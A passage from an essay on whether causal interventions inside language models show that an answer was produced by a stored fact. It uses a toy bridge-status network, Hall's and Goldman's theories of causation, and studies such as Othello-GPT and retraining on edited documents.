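Across six small models, intervening on the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, including when the researchers also replaced the state for one other part of the text at that layer. Most of the effects at those places were small.

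Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to what the search rewards. Distributed alignment search normally keeps rewarding a direction for making the source's answer more likely. At the last state before the output, where copying the whole state is equivalent to swapping the whole text, directions found this way exceeded the full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. When they rewarded the search for matching the full effect instead, the typical result was within 3% of that effect.

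For the bridge model, we would copy the whole state from the "closed" report before testing any direction. If copying the whole state barely changes the answer but patching a learned direction reverses it, the reversal is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses the status there. Comparing effect sizes would not reveal the problem in the toy network, where the misleading patch and the whole-state patch both give 5.

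### When the search does the work

Distributed alignment search looks only for directions, so it allows only linear maps from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The definition of a match doesn't require linear maps, and there is evidence that models store some information in more complicated ways, so it seems natural to allow more flexible maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any map at all, we can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, roughly that different inputs put the network in different states and that suitable states could produce any output. In the bridge example, even an untrained network will usually be in a different state after reading "closed" than after reading "open", because the words differ. A flexible enough map can detect which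 word it was, compute the algorithm's answer, and put the network in a state that produces that answer, so the map solves the task and the network only passes on the result.

Their experiments support this. When they repeated the original tests on the network that compares two pairs of objects, using more flexible maps, the first layer was no longer easier to match than later ones. They also reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100% with untrained language models and found matches for trained models too small to do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to get a perfect score, which suggests that training does put something in the network that the score alone can't reveal.

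Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't cover linear maps. But if a test allows only linear maps, a failure may mean only that the model stores the variable in some other form, and they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Restricting the maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote a 2024 benchmark, CausalGym, which reports that even distributed alignment search, which uses linear maps, finds effects in an untrained network.

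Other precautions compare the score with what the search could achieve without the network. Scoring a direction on new examples also helps. Wu and colleagues criticize an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, because almost any model that gives answers will have some direction that makes it return the source's answer. But new examples can miss problems too. In a version of the task with two names, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions exceeded the full effect on unfamiliar sentence patterns in all 13 cases.

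As a precaution, CausalGym runs the search again on a control task with arbitrary labels and subtracts that score. On this measure, distributed alignment search typically did no better than copying the whole state in seven of nine model sizes. We could run a similar control for the bridge by applying the same search to an untrained copy of the model. If the trained model scored 85% and the untrained one 80%, we could attribute most of the trained model's score to the search.

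### A state for truth

The bridge test looks for a state that carries one fact. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a more general one, which carries whether a statement is true. They recorded a language model's states as it read simple statements that were clearly true or clearly false, and the states for true statements separated from those for false ones along a direction. When they shifted the state along that direction as the model judged a statement, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

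This shows that the model's verdict depends on the state, at least for simple statements like these. It is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily reaches its verdicts this way, because shifting a state along a direction can take it out of its normal range. It is also unclear whether the direction represents truth. Statements that people commonly make also tend to be true, so a direction that represented how common a statement is could behave similarly on easy examples. To distinguish the two, we would need statements whose truth and commonness differ, such as popular misconceptions.

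Still, an intervention can test whether a model's output depends on a state, which merely reading the state cannot do. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a 2026 result by Konrad and colleagues in which a simple linear method could read a text's moral framing off a model's states, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

A model could pass a test on one question and still handle every other question about the same fact separately. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) thinks this matters for whether a model knows anything. Budding draws on Martin Davies's 1990 account, in which tacit knowledge lies between storing a rule explicitly, as a database does, and merely behaving as if one followed it.

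Davies's main condition is causal systematicity. When several inputs and outputs form a pattern, such as questions about the Eiffel Tower with the answer "Paris", a single internal mechanism, which he calls a causal common factor, must be involved in all of them. A network that had memorized each question and answer separately might give the same answers but would fail the condition.

Interventions can distinguish a common factor behind a pattern of answers from separately memorized connections. Changing a common factor should change every answer in the pattern and no others, while changing one memorized connection should change only one answer. For the bridge, we could patch the state and ask whether the bridge is open, whether a driver can cross this morning, and whether she should take the ferry. If all three answers change together, that is better evidence of a stored status than a hundred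 patches tested with the same question.

Davies himself thought neural networks could not have tacit knowledge, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts and so have no shared feature to engage a common mechanism. Budding replies that language models represent similar words and phrases in similar ways, and she thinks this is enough.

Budding's main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They changed the model's weights, so the edit applied to every later text, whereas a patch affects only one run. The new answer largely carried over to paraphrases, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Neither result was perfect, so Budding takes them as preliminary evidence of a common factor.

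Budding is also cautious about the method. Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits at other layers worked about as well as edits where Meng's tracing method had located the fact, so the tracing may not find the common factor. One explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that an edit can work by switching on a dormant pathway, whether or not the model stored the fact there. Budding adds that a model may spread the factor over several layers and that an edit may change more than researchers intend. She doubts that researchers are always entitled to interpret their interventions causally, and suggests judging the interventions by explicit criteria such as Woodward's.

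Even a clear case of tacit knowledge would not settle whether a model knows something in Goldman's sense, because Davies's conditions concern how a system produces its answers, not whether the answers are true. If Meng's edit did change a common factor, the edited model has tacit knowledge of a false rule, according to which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Budding sets aside stronger notions of knowledge.

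## Whether a passed test shows production

A patch that changes the answer shows that the answer depended on the replaced state, but not that the state helped to produce it. Inside a model, as in Hall's stories about the bottle and the escort, either production or dependence can occur without the other. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how.

### Three ways to answer "open"

Suppose a network reads the bridge report and computes

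score = 2r + 2b − 2s.

The model answers "open" if the score is above 1 and "closed" otherwise. Each part is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Part r is active if the status line reads "open". Part b responds to weekdays, and part s is a suppressor that pushes the answer toward "closed". The report contains "Tuesday" and "Status: open". We can remove a part by setting it to 0, and the effect depends on how the parts are connected.

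In a case of preemption, b is a backup that becomes active on weekdays only if r is inactive. With this report, r is 1, b and s are 0, and the score is 2. If we remove r, b becomes active and the score is still 2, so the answer doesn't depend on r. But the whole score came from r, which produced the answer much as Suzy's rock broke the bottle. If we remove r and also hold b at 0, its actual value, the score falls to 0 and the network answers "closed".

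In a case of overdetermination, b responds to weekdays regardless of r. Both parts are active and the score is 4. Removing r lowers the score to 2, but the network still answers "open". Holding b at its actual value makes no difference here, because that value is 1.

In a case of double prevention, b is inactive, and the report's remarks about wind would activate s if a guard, g, didn't block it. If we remove g, s becomes active, the score drops from 2 to 0 and the network answers "closed". The answer depends on g, but g adds nothing to the score, so g plays the role of Billy's shot in the escort story.

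| Case | Part removed | Score before | Score after | Score after, holding b at its actual value | Did the part help to produce "open"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | r | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Overdetermination | r | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Double prevention | g | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |

So neither a passed nor a failed test settles whether production occurred. A researcher who replaced r with its value from a "closed" report would still get "open" in the first two cases, and might wrongly conclude that the status line played no part in the answer.

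An interchange test can also lead to the opposite mistake if the guard's activity depends on the status line. Suppose that r is active for every report about the bridge, that s is active unless the guard g blocks it, and that g is active only if the status line reads "open". If we swap g between reports, the answer follows the source's status every time, so g passes the test. But g still works only by blocking s, which would have prevented the answer.

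Definitions of an actual cause can deal with some of the failed tests. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies one of Joseph Halpern's definitions to networks. Under this definition, we can hold any other parts of the network at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. In the preemption case we can hold b at 0, so r is a cause. In the overdetermination case neither r nor b passes alone, but together they form one cause, because we have to change both to change the answer. However, g also counts as a cause, so the definition doesn't separate production from dependence.

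Whether the model needed a state therefore depends on what we hold fixed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers who claim a model needed a state must specify what they held fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists two assumptions behind patching that researchers often leave unstated. The patched parts must cover every causal route to the answer, and the patch must not activate a dormant parallel route. Removing r in the preemption case violates the second assumption, because it activates b.

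### What the yes-or-no answer hides

In the overdetermination case, the answer stays the same when we remove r, but the score falls from 4 to 2. A researcher who records the score can see that r was contributing. The score doesn't help in the preemption case, because b replaces r's contribution exactly. If b added only 1.2, the answer would still be "open", but the score would fall from 2 to 1.2 and reveal r's contribution.

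*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured both answers and scores in models that take images as well as text. It studied attention heads that favor the answer learned in training when the image conflicts with it. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers removed 21 such heads together. Of the answers that changed, 85.5% did not change when any one head was removed alone. Removing single heads still reduced the learned answer's lead in score by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. Redundancy was lower in PaliGemma 3B, where only 35.3% of the changed answers required removing more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

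Mueller thinks graded scores only shift the problem. Two parts can push a third so far that more input hardly changes it. For example, if a later step in the bridge network capped every score at 2, removing r in the overdetermination case would again change nothing. Researchers also usually keep only the parts whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold, which turns a graded measure back into a yes-or-no one.

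Another question is how large a contribution has to be. Suppose b added only 0.5 when active, so that the score with both parts active was 2.5. Removing r would change the answer and removing b wouldn't, even though b added something. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) discusses a case like this, in which Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half. Halpern's definition doesn't count Jane as a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given him nothing. But if Julie's only alternative was to give him half a dose, it does count Jane, even though what the two women actually did is the same.

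Dyrkolbotn thinks we should count anyone who contributed as a cause, because any line between a 1% dose and a 99% dose would be arbitrary. In a neural network, this would make nearly everything a cause, since each running sum adds up the contributions of many parts.

### Redundant parts in real models

Mueller's 2024 paper argues that tests which remove one part at a time will systematically miss parts that duplicate one another. He thinks trained networks contain a lot of duplication, partly because researchers can delete many of a network's weights without much loss of performance. He objects to accepting a few missed parts to keep the search manageable, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, and the search would tend to miss those kinds in particular.

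He could already cite preemption in large models, where some attention heads take over when researchers remove others. He knew of no case in a large language model where several parts were active at once and each was enough to produce the effect. He suspected that the contributions of active parts usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, came close to finding such a case in GPT-2 small. They looked for connections that denoising found and noising missed, a sign that either of two inputs is enough to activate the next part. They called this arrangement an OR gate. Removing one connection from an OR gate made little difference to the output. The connections into a gate almost always came from parts with the same function, so they seem interchangeable.

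This looks more like overdetermination than preemption. If restoring either of two inputs brings the effect back, both must have been active in the clean run, because restoring a dormant backup to its clean value would do nothing. But Chen and colleagues measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, so we can't tell from their results whether any particular answer was overdetermined. Their sorting also assumes that the two searches are comparable when they return about the same number of connections. Connections whose effects added up contributed far more to the output than those in OR gates, which supports Mueller's suspicion.

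Removing several parts at once can reveal redundancy, though the results can be hard to interpret. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models learn to use context to interpret ambiguous words, found that removing two heads together from a tiny model did much more damage than removing either alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that in GPT-2 large, removing the five heads that respond most clearly to repeated text produced only 3.6% of the full effect, while removing the whole group of 184 heads they belong to produced more than the full effect. But that group is a quarter of the model's heads, and removing comparison groups also produced more than 20% of the effect.

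In the overdetermination case, removing r or b alone leaves the answer unchanged and removing both changes it, so the joint damage is larger than the sum of the separate damages. Joint damage is smaller than the sum when two parts are links in one chain, because breaking either link already does all the damage. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which removes pairs of heads from a small physics model, gets this comparison backwards when it treats joint damage smaller than the sum as a sign of redundancy.

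*Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that overdetermination is a problem for anyone who uses an interventionist theory of causation, so it is not a special objection to interpretability. This is a fair defense of using patching to find causes, but one failed patch doesn't show that a state played no part in producing the output.

### Dependence that doesn't carry over

Mueller's other objection concerns chains of dependence. Suppose that in the guard example the remark about wind activates g as well as threatening to activate s. The answer depends on g, and g depends on the remark. But if we delete the remark, nothing activates s, so the score stays at 2 and the answer does not depend on the remark. Like the alarm clock in the escort story, the remark both creates a threat and removes it.

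Halpern has worked out conditions under which the last part of a chain of dependence also depends on the first. One set requires that every route from the first part to the last goes through the middle part, and that the first part can bring about every value the middle part can take. Mueller thinks a single neuron or head will rarely meet such conditions. The running sums at the end of a layer come closer, because everything the earlier layers have computed passes through them, but they are hard to interpret as a whole.

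His example from a real model is Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million weights, which can predict that "4" comes next in a numbered list. Samuel Marks and colleagues had looked for the features that affect this prediction. A feature is a pattern in the activations that a second network has learned to pick out, often one that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Marks and colleagues found that the model copies from earlier lists in the text and also has a general mechanism for continuing a sequence. The general mechanism seemed to begin with a feature in layer 3, but the results did not explain how that feature arose.

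Mueller repeated the search, but looked for what affected the layer 3 feature instead of what affected the final prediction. This time he found a chain of features leading up to it. Some early features responded to particular numbers, later ones to lists of numbers in any order, and even later ones to increasing sequences. These features seem to help produce the answer, but a search that keeps only what directly affects the answer leaves them out.

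Searching link by link has a drawback too. Mueller's search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, and he thinks they may have turned up only because the texts he used contain many citations.

### What a connected process would be

If production requires a connected process, we need to know what counts as one inside a model. Physical continuity is too weak a criterion. Each layer computes its numbers from the previous layer's, so a physical chain connects every word of the report to the answer, including words that make no difference to it.

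Mueller considers Wesley Salmon's idea that a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect. In some networks, this quantity might be related to a state that the network carries from one word to the next. But he doesn't know what it would be in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

*Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that some researchers favor a narrow definition of "mechanistic interpretability", on which an explanation must give a complete causal pathway from the model's input, through its internal states, to its output. This is closer to what production requires, but we still need a way to tell which of a model's many pathways produced the output. Three kinds of test come closer to doing this than an ordinary patch does.

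### Freezing the other routes

Path patching changes a state's effect along one route while keeping the other routes as they were. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find which attention heads pass information to which others. To test the route from head A to a later head B, the researchers:

1. Run the model on the clean text with A's activation corrupted, and store the activation that B then has.
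2. Run the model on the clean text again, replacing only B's activation with the stored one, and measure the change in the output.

In the second run A has its clean value, so any change in the output comes from A's effect on B.

This is close to Woodward's rule. In the preemption case, we remove r's direct contribution to the score but let b respond as if r were still active. Then b stays at 0, the score falls to 0, and we find that r is a cause, which the ordinary patch missed. In the overdetermination case, the network still answers "open". The test also counts g as a cause, because g affects the score through s. So a state can pass the test without helping to produce the answer.

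*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to find the heads that keep track of objects in a text. It found 50 heads for objects that the text describes as being somewhere, and 33 for objects that someone puts somewhere. The paper also studied Llama 3.1 70B, but used the smaller model for this check because patching a large model takes so much computation. *APP* (2025), which proposes a faster version of path patching, also describes the amount of computation as a problem for this kind of search.

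### Running the circuit alone

A circuit is a set of a model's parts and connections that carries out a task. To test whether a circuit is enough for the task, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and check whether the model still gives the right answer. This is close to Hall's test of whether a set of events would have been enough if nothing else had happened.

In the preemption case, r is enough by itself. It is also enough in the double prevention case if we set everything else to 0, including s. The smallest circuit therefore leaves out g, as Hall's analysis leaves out Billy's shot.

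The entity-tracking researchers tested their circuits this way. The 33 heads for objects that someone puts somewhere weren't enough, so they added heads until the circuit's accuracy reached 90% of the full model's, which took 41. The circuit for described objects did better than the full model, apparently because it left out heads that work against the right answer. *APP* warns that automated searches can leave out such heads. Those heads also affect the full model's answers, so a circuit without them can't be the whole process behind those answers.

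Overdetermination causes a different problem. If r and b are both active, either one is a sufficient circuit, and the smallest circuit contains only one of them. Chen and colleagues prove that a circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to match the model as closely as possible. Chance can determine which one a search keeps, and standard searches found circuits that varied more between runs than those found by a search that combined noising and denoising. Both kinds of circuit matched the model's output about equally well, so a good match doesn't show whether a circuit is missing half of an overdetermined process. Hall's remedy is to look at a case without the second process.

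The main difference from Hall's analysis is that we can't make nothing else happen inside a network, because every part outside the circuit must have some value. If we take those values from a report in which g is inactive and s is active, r alone gives a score of 0 and no longer looks sufficient.

### Adding up contributions

Attribution graphs show how much each active part contributed to the others and to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. They first train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at any point in a text. The imitation is imperfect, so for the text they are studying they add correction terms that make every output match exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text reads from earlier ones. Each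 feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the text and the correction terms, where

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × fixed weight.

The graph shows these contributions as links, and the researchers remove the unimportant ones to make it readable. With their usual settings, about a tenth of the features and other items remain, and the graph explains only about 20% less of the behavior.

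In the bridge network, r contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the score in both the preemption and overdetermination cases. The weekday contributes 0 under preemption and 2 under overdetermination. In the double prevention case, s is inactive and the graph includes only active features, so g has nothing to contribute to and is left out. The graph therefore matches Hall's analysis of production in all three cases. The contributions are also close to a conserved quantity, because those to each feature add up exactly to its input.

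Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Their attribution graph had three main paths, which started at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features that promote the word's first letter, then through features that promote "DAG". The word "National" had little influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns. The method freezes these patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why.

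A bigger limitation is that the sums describe a model with substitute parts. Without the correction terms, the largest substitute agreed with the original 18-layer model on only half of the test texts, a set that excluded predictions the original got wrong or was very confident about. With them, the outputs match on the text under study, but the two models may still use different mechanisms. The researchers therefore changed features in the original model, and they report that the effects were "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graph, apart from some deviations.

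*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar check on an image generator and concluded that its substitute matched the original about as well as a substitute had in earlier work on a language model. But the match was loose among pairs of features with low or middling predicted influence. Two such pairs with about the same predicted influence in the graph could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects.

The graph can also show the wrong chain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model with known workings to test the type of substitute network that Ameisen and colleagues use. The substitute could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. This matters for production because Hall requires earlier causes to act through later ones. Suppose the status line activates one part, which activates another, which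 produces the answer. A graph in which both parts respond directly to the status line gets the chain wrong, even if its sums are right.

Comparing outputs doesn't always show which chain is real. In an online discussion of such substitutes, Lange gives the example of two programs that multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

Combining a graph with interventions can make it safer to use. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models plan a rhyme in advance. To count as planning, the model had to represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation had to affect which word it wrote. Most planning that met both conditions would involve a real causal chain as well as dependence. But a real plan could fail the second condition if the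 model had a backup that could supply the same word.

### When a zero is an absence

Hall's analysis relies on a distinction between events, which can produce things, and absences, which can't. An activation is just a number, and nothing about the number 0 makes it an absence. Suppose we describe the suppressor by a new quantity u = 1 − s, which is 1 when the suppressor is inactive. The formula becomes

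score = 2r + 2b + 2u − 2.

In the double prevention case, g now makes u equal to 1, and u adds 2 to the score. So g seems to help produce the answer, although the network is the same and every report still gets the same score.

Hall accepts that the same part can be a producer in a simple description and only a preventer in a more detailed one, and he holds that the right amount of detail depends on the context. But the formulas with s and u are equally detailed, so choosing a level of detail doesn't settle whether g helps to produce the answer.

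The features in an attribution graph partly solve this problem. Each is exactly 0 unless its input passes a threshold, so an inactive feature is at least in a distinct state, where it contributes nothing. But these features belong to the substitute network, and a running sum has no such threshold.

We could instead treat a state's average value as the absence and any departure from it as an event. Suppose a state is 1 for "open" and −1 for "closed", and 95% of the reports say "open", so the average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A report that the bridge is open would then hardly count as an event, because it moves the state by only 0.1, while a report that it is closed moves it by 1.9. The reverse would be true if we averaged over reports from a bridge that is usually closed. But what a model's state produces shouldn't depend on which other reports we collected.

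Beckers and Vennekens let absences be links in a productive chain, so on their account g helps to produce the answer under either formula, whichever value we call an absence. But production then no longer distinguishes Billy's shot from Suzy's flight.

Removing g lowers the score from 2 to 0 whichever formula we use, so we can't use patching to decide what counts as an absence. A researcher who says that a state produced an answer in Hall's sense therefore has to define absence and defend that definition on grounds other than the patch.

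## From the fact in the world to the state inside the model

Patching tests the link between a state the model has already computed and its answer, but Goldman's condition also covers the link between the fact and that state. Suppose the bridge operator overslept this morning and, without looking at the barriers, copied a Tuesday report from last year and sent it out. The bridge happens to be open, so the report is correct. The model reads "Status: open", stores the status and answers "open". If we replace the stored status with one from a "closed" report, the answer changes. The answer doesn't depend on the weekday or on any backup or dormant pathway. The model passes every test we can run on its internals, but its answer is true by luck.

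This is like the Ford that Jones won in a raffle. Smith's friend was right about the old car, which had nothing to do with the new one, and last year's report was right about the bridge last year. If the bridge had stayed open ever since, Goldman could find a connection, because whatever opened it last year would have caused both the report and the bridge being open today. We can rule this out by supposing that a storm closed the bridge in the winter and a crew reopened it in the spring.

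A better internal test wouldn't show whether the operator checked the barriers or copied the report. The operator would have typed the same words either way, and only the source of those words differs, so every patch has the same result in both cases.

We therefore have to ask about the link from the fact to the state separately. Would the state have been different if the bridge had been closed? Did the bridge being open help produce the state?

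### When the fact arrives through the prompt or a tool

If the model gets its information while it is answering, from a report in the prompt or a tool such as a search engine, an experimenter can also intervene outside the model. She can edit the report's status line, or she can change the fact itself by lowering the barriers. Editing the line shows only that the model's internal state depends on the text, which is true even when the report is copied. She has to lower the barriers to find out that the copied report would still read "open".

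Lowering the barriers tests whether the model's state depends on the bridge being open, but the open bridge can help to produce that state even when the state doesn't depend on it. Suppose the operator does look at the barriers, sees that they are up and types "open". His manager, who hates complaints, would have changed "closed" to "open" before the report went out. The open bridge helped to produce the report, and through it the model's state. But if the experimenter lowers the barriers, the report, the state and the answer all stay the same, because the manager is a backup, like Billy with his rock.

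Dependence can also be present without production. Suppose a model reads a status page that shows "open" by default, and a switch on the barriers changes the page to "closed" when they come down. The model's state depends on the bridge, since lowering the barriers would change it. But while the barriers are up, the switch does nothing, and on Hall's analysis an absence can't produce anything.

To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs to know how the record came about, for instance from timestamps and a log of who changed what. She couldn't learn this from a patch or from an experiment with the barriers alone.

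Tools can fail in ways that amount to a copied report. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Brett Reynolds, 2026) describes several such failures in retrieval, where a system searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the model's prompt. An out-of-date index can supply an outdated record, or the search can find a passage that shares the question's wording but not its subject. Reynolds calls this kind of retrieval "decorative" because the search ran but the facts didn't constrain the answer. If the outdated record happens to be right, checking the answer won't reveal the fault.

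### A game in which every link can be changed

We can rarely change the facts just to see what a model does, but we can in board games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the game of Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Because a single move can change several squares, a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are where. But *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the moves and the rules together determine the board exactly.

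Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. They checked how often each copy's top prediction for the next move was illegal. They also trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict from a copy's activations whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe can use only weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear one can find more complicated patterns. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

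| Training | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorized games can't explain the low error rate. The researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, and trained another copy on the rest. Its top predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

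To test whether the model uses its internal board, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the nonlinear probe gave a different reading for that square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. In 1,000 positions that a legal game could reach, the model made an average of 0.12 errors, while its predictions before the edit would have had 2.68 errors against the edited board. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Those positions were not in its training data, so it can't have memorized which moves were legal in them.

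The edits worked best when the researchers repeated them at every layer from the fourth on. In one example, after a single edit, the next layer restored the original disc. The model was probably reading the board again from its states at earlier moves, which the edit hadn't touched. This recovery is a real counterpart to the backup in the bridge network. Editing only one layer could have made the internal board look less important than it was.

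In Othello-GPT, a researcher can also test the link from fact to state by changing the moves and checking whether the internal board changes to match. The probe's accuracy over many games is good evidence that the internal board depends on the moves, because each new list of moves is such a test. The evidence for production is weaker. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work that found a neuron that fires after a move traps discs and flips those discs on the model's internal board. This looks like one link in a connected chain from the moves to the state. The moves cause both the position on the board and the model's state, as in Goldman's common-cause pattern, so the position is not itself a link in that chain.

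Later work has confirmed the internal board and added qualifications. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Nanda and colleagues' 2023 finding that linear methods can read and edit the board after all, if we describe each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the model's top prediction was a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. A linear probe was right about 99% of the time and recovered 92% of the information missed by a guess that ignores all the flips.

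But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites evidence that the model also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so the internal board explains only part of the model's behavior. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model assigns to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58, even though its top prediction is almost always legal.

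The championship model is much weaker than the model trained on random games. When *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) replaced some moves with other legal ones, the random-games model continued almost perfectly, while the championship model failed at once. According to Cao and colleagues, the championship model may also accept a move after one opening but reject it after a different opening that leads to the same board. Its internal state therefore follows the board only for games like those it has seen. On ordinary championship games, its top prediction is still legal about 95% of the time.

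Even in Othello, the model may be given a copied report. Suppose someone gives it the moves of an old game, and by coincidence the players at the table have just reached the same position. The model works out the board and names a legal move, but it is right about the game on the table only by luck. The model's internals might reveal a list of moves that breaks the rules. Cao and colleagues measured how far the model's state moves from one turn to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, their measure picked out the illegal move about 68% of the time, and about 75% of the time when they applied it to features that a second network had extracted. But the moves of the old game are all legal, so a test like this couldn't show that they came from the wrong game.

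### When the model learned the fact in training

A model can also answer questions when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. If we ask where the Eiffel Tower is, the answer comes from weights set during training. If someone moved the tower to Rome tomorrow, the model would still answer "Paris".

To test whether a model's answer depends on a fact, we have to imagine the fact being different early enough to change the training data. If Eiffel had built his tower in Lyon, people would have written that it was in Lyon, and a model trained on their writing would answer "Lyon". Changing the fact after training tests whether the answer keeps up with the world. An answer that doesn't keep up may still have depended on the fact.

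Human memory works in a similar way. In *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, a fact still counts as a cause of a belief that memory has preserved. For a model, the chain would be

fact → witness → documents → weights → internal state → answer,

with the weights in the place of memory. A chain like this can connect the answer to the fact even though nobody can now change the answer by changing the fact.

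It doesn't matter that the chain ended years ago if the fact is settled, such as the year of Lincoln's birth, but it does matter if the fact can change, such as whether a bridge is open. If the model learned from old reports that the bridge was open, and it answers "open" this morning, its answer is like the copied report.

The comparison with testimony is also imperfect. A productive chain may connect the fact to the model, but Goldman also required the believer to reconstruct that chain, as his listener does by making inferences about the witness. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better, and probably nothing in this process corresponds to those inferences.

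### Changing the documents

Researchers can't move the Eiffel Tower, but they can change the text about it that a model is trained on. Without such experiments, they have to rely on correlations. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appears in the training text, the more likely the model is to recall it (a correlation of 0.93, with frequency on a logarithmic scale). This doesn't show that the extra mentions cause better recall, since facts that people mention often may also be easier to guess.

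Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the training documents directly. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have published the training text and copies of the model saved at many points in training. The researchers chose facts that the model had learned during a particular stretch of training, such as the capital of France. They then replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones and repeated that stretch, starting from the copy saved before it.

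One experiment replaced every document in a stretch of the training data that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". These made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The model got fewer of these facts right, but it still scored 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. A second experiment replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, and the model didn't learn the facts at all. Its accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either experiment. Moving documents with both names to an earlier stretch helped the model learn the facts sooner.

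These experiments support dependence, because accuracy changed with the documents, but they don't show which documents helped to produce a given answer. If ten articles report where the tower is, removing one could change nothing even if all ten contributed, because the other nine might be enough for the model to learn it. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that earlier documents, or chains of facts across several documents, may explain what the model still learned. They also point out that two names can appear together in a document that doesn't state the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) similarly found that the documents that state a fact are not always the ones that most influence the model's answer, though the two match more closely in better models.

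A retraining experiment is also less precise than a patch. Nadkarni and colleagues got somewhat different models even when they repeated the same training on the same documents, so they averaged over several runs. Because retraining on the same documents might also have changed this morning's answer, we can be less sure that the answer depended on a document than that it depended on a state.

An answer may depend on some documents that aren't about the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports experiments in which models read facts written only as statements and then had to give them in a list. The models never succeeded. Accuracy rose to 74.4% when the researchers rewrote 20% of the facts as requests, even though none of the rewritten facts were tested. The documents about the other facts taught the model how to answer, much as oxygen lets lightning start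 a fire. It is reasonable to count them as causes of the answer, but they don't connect it to the fact.

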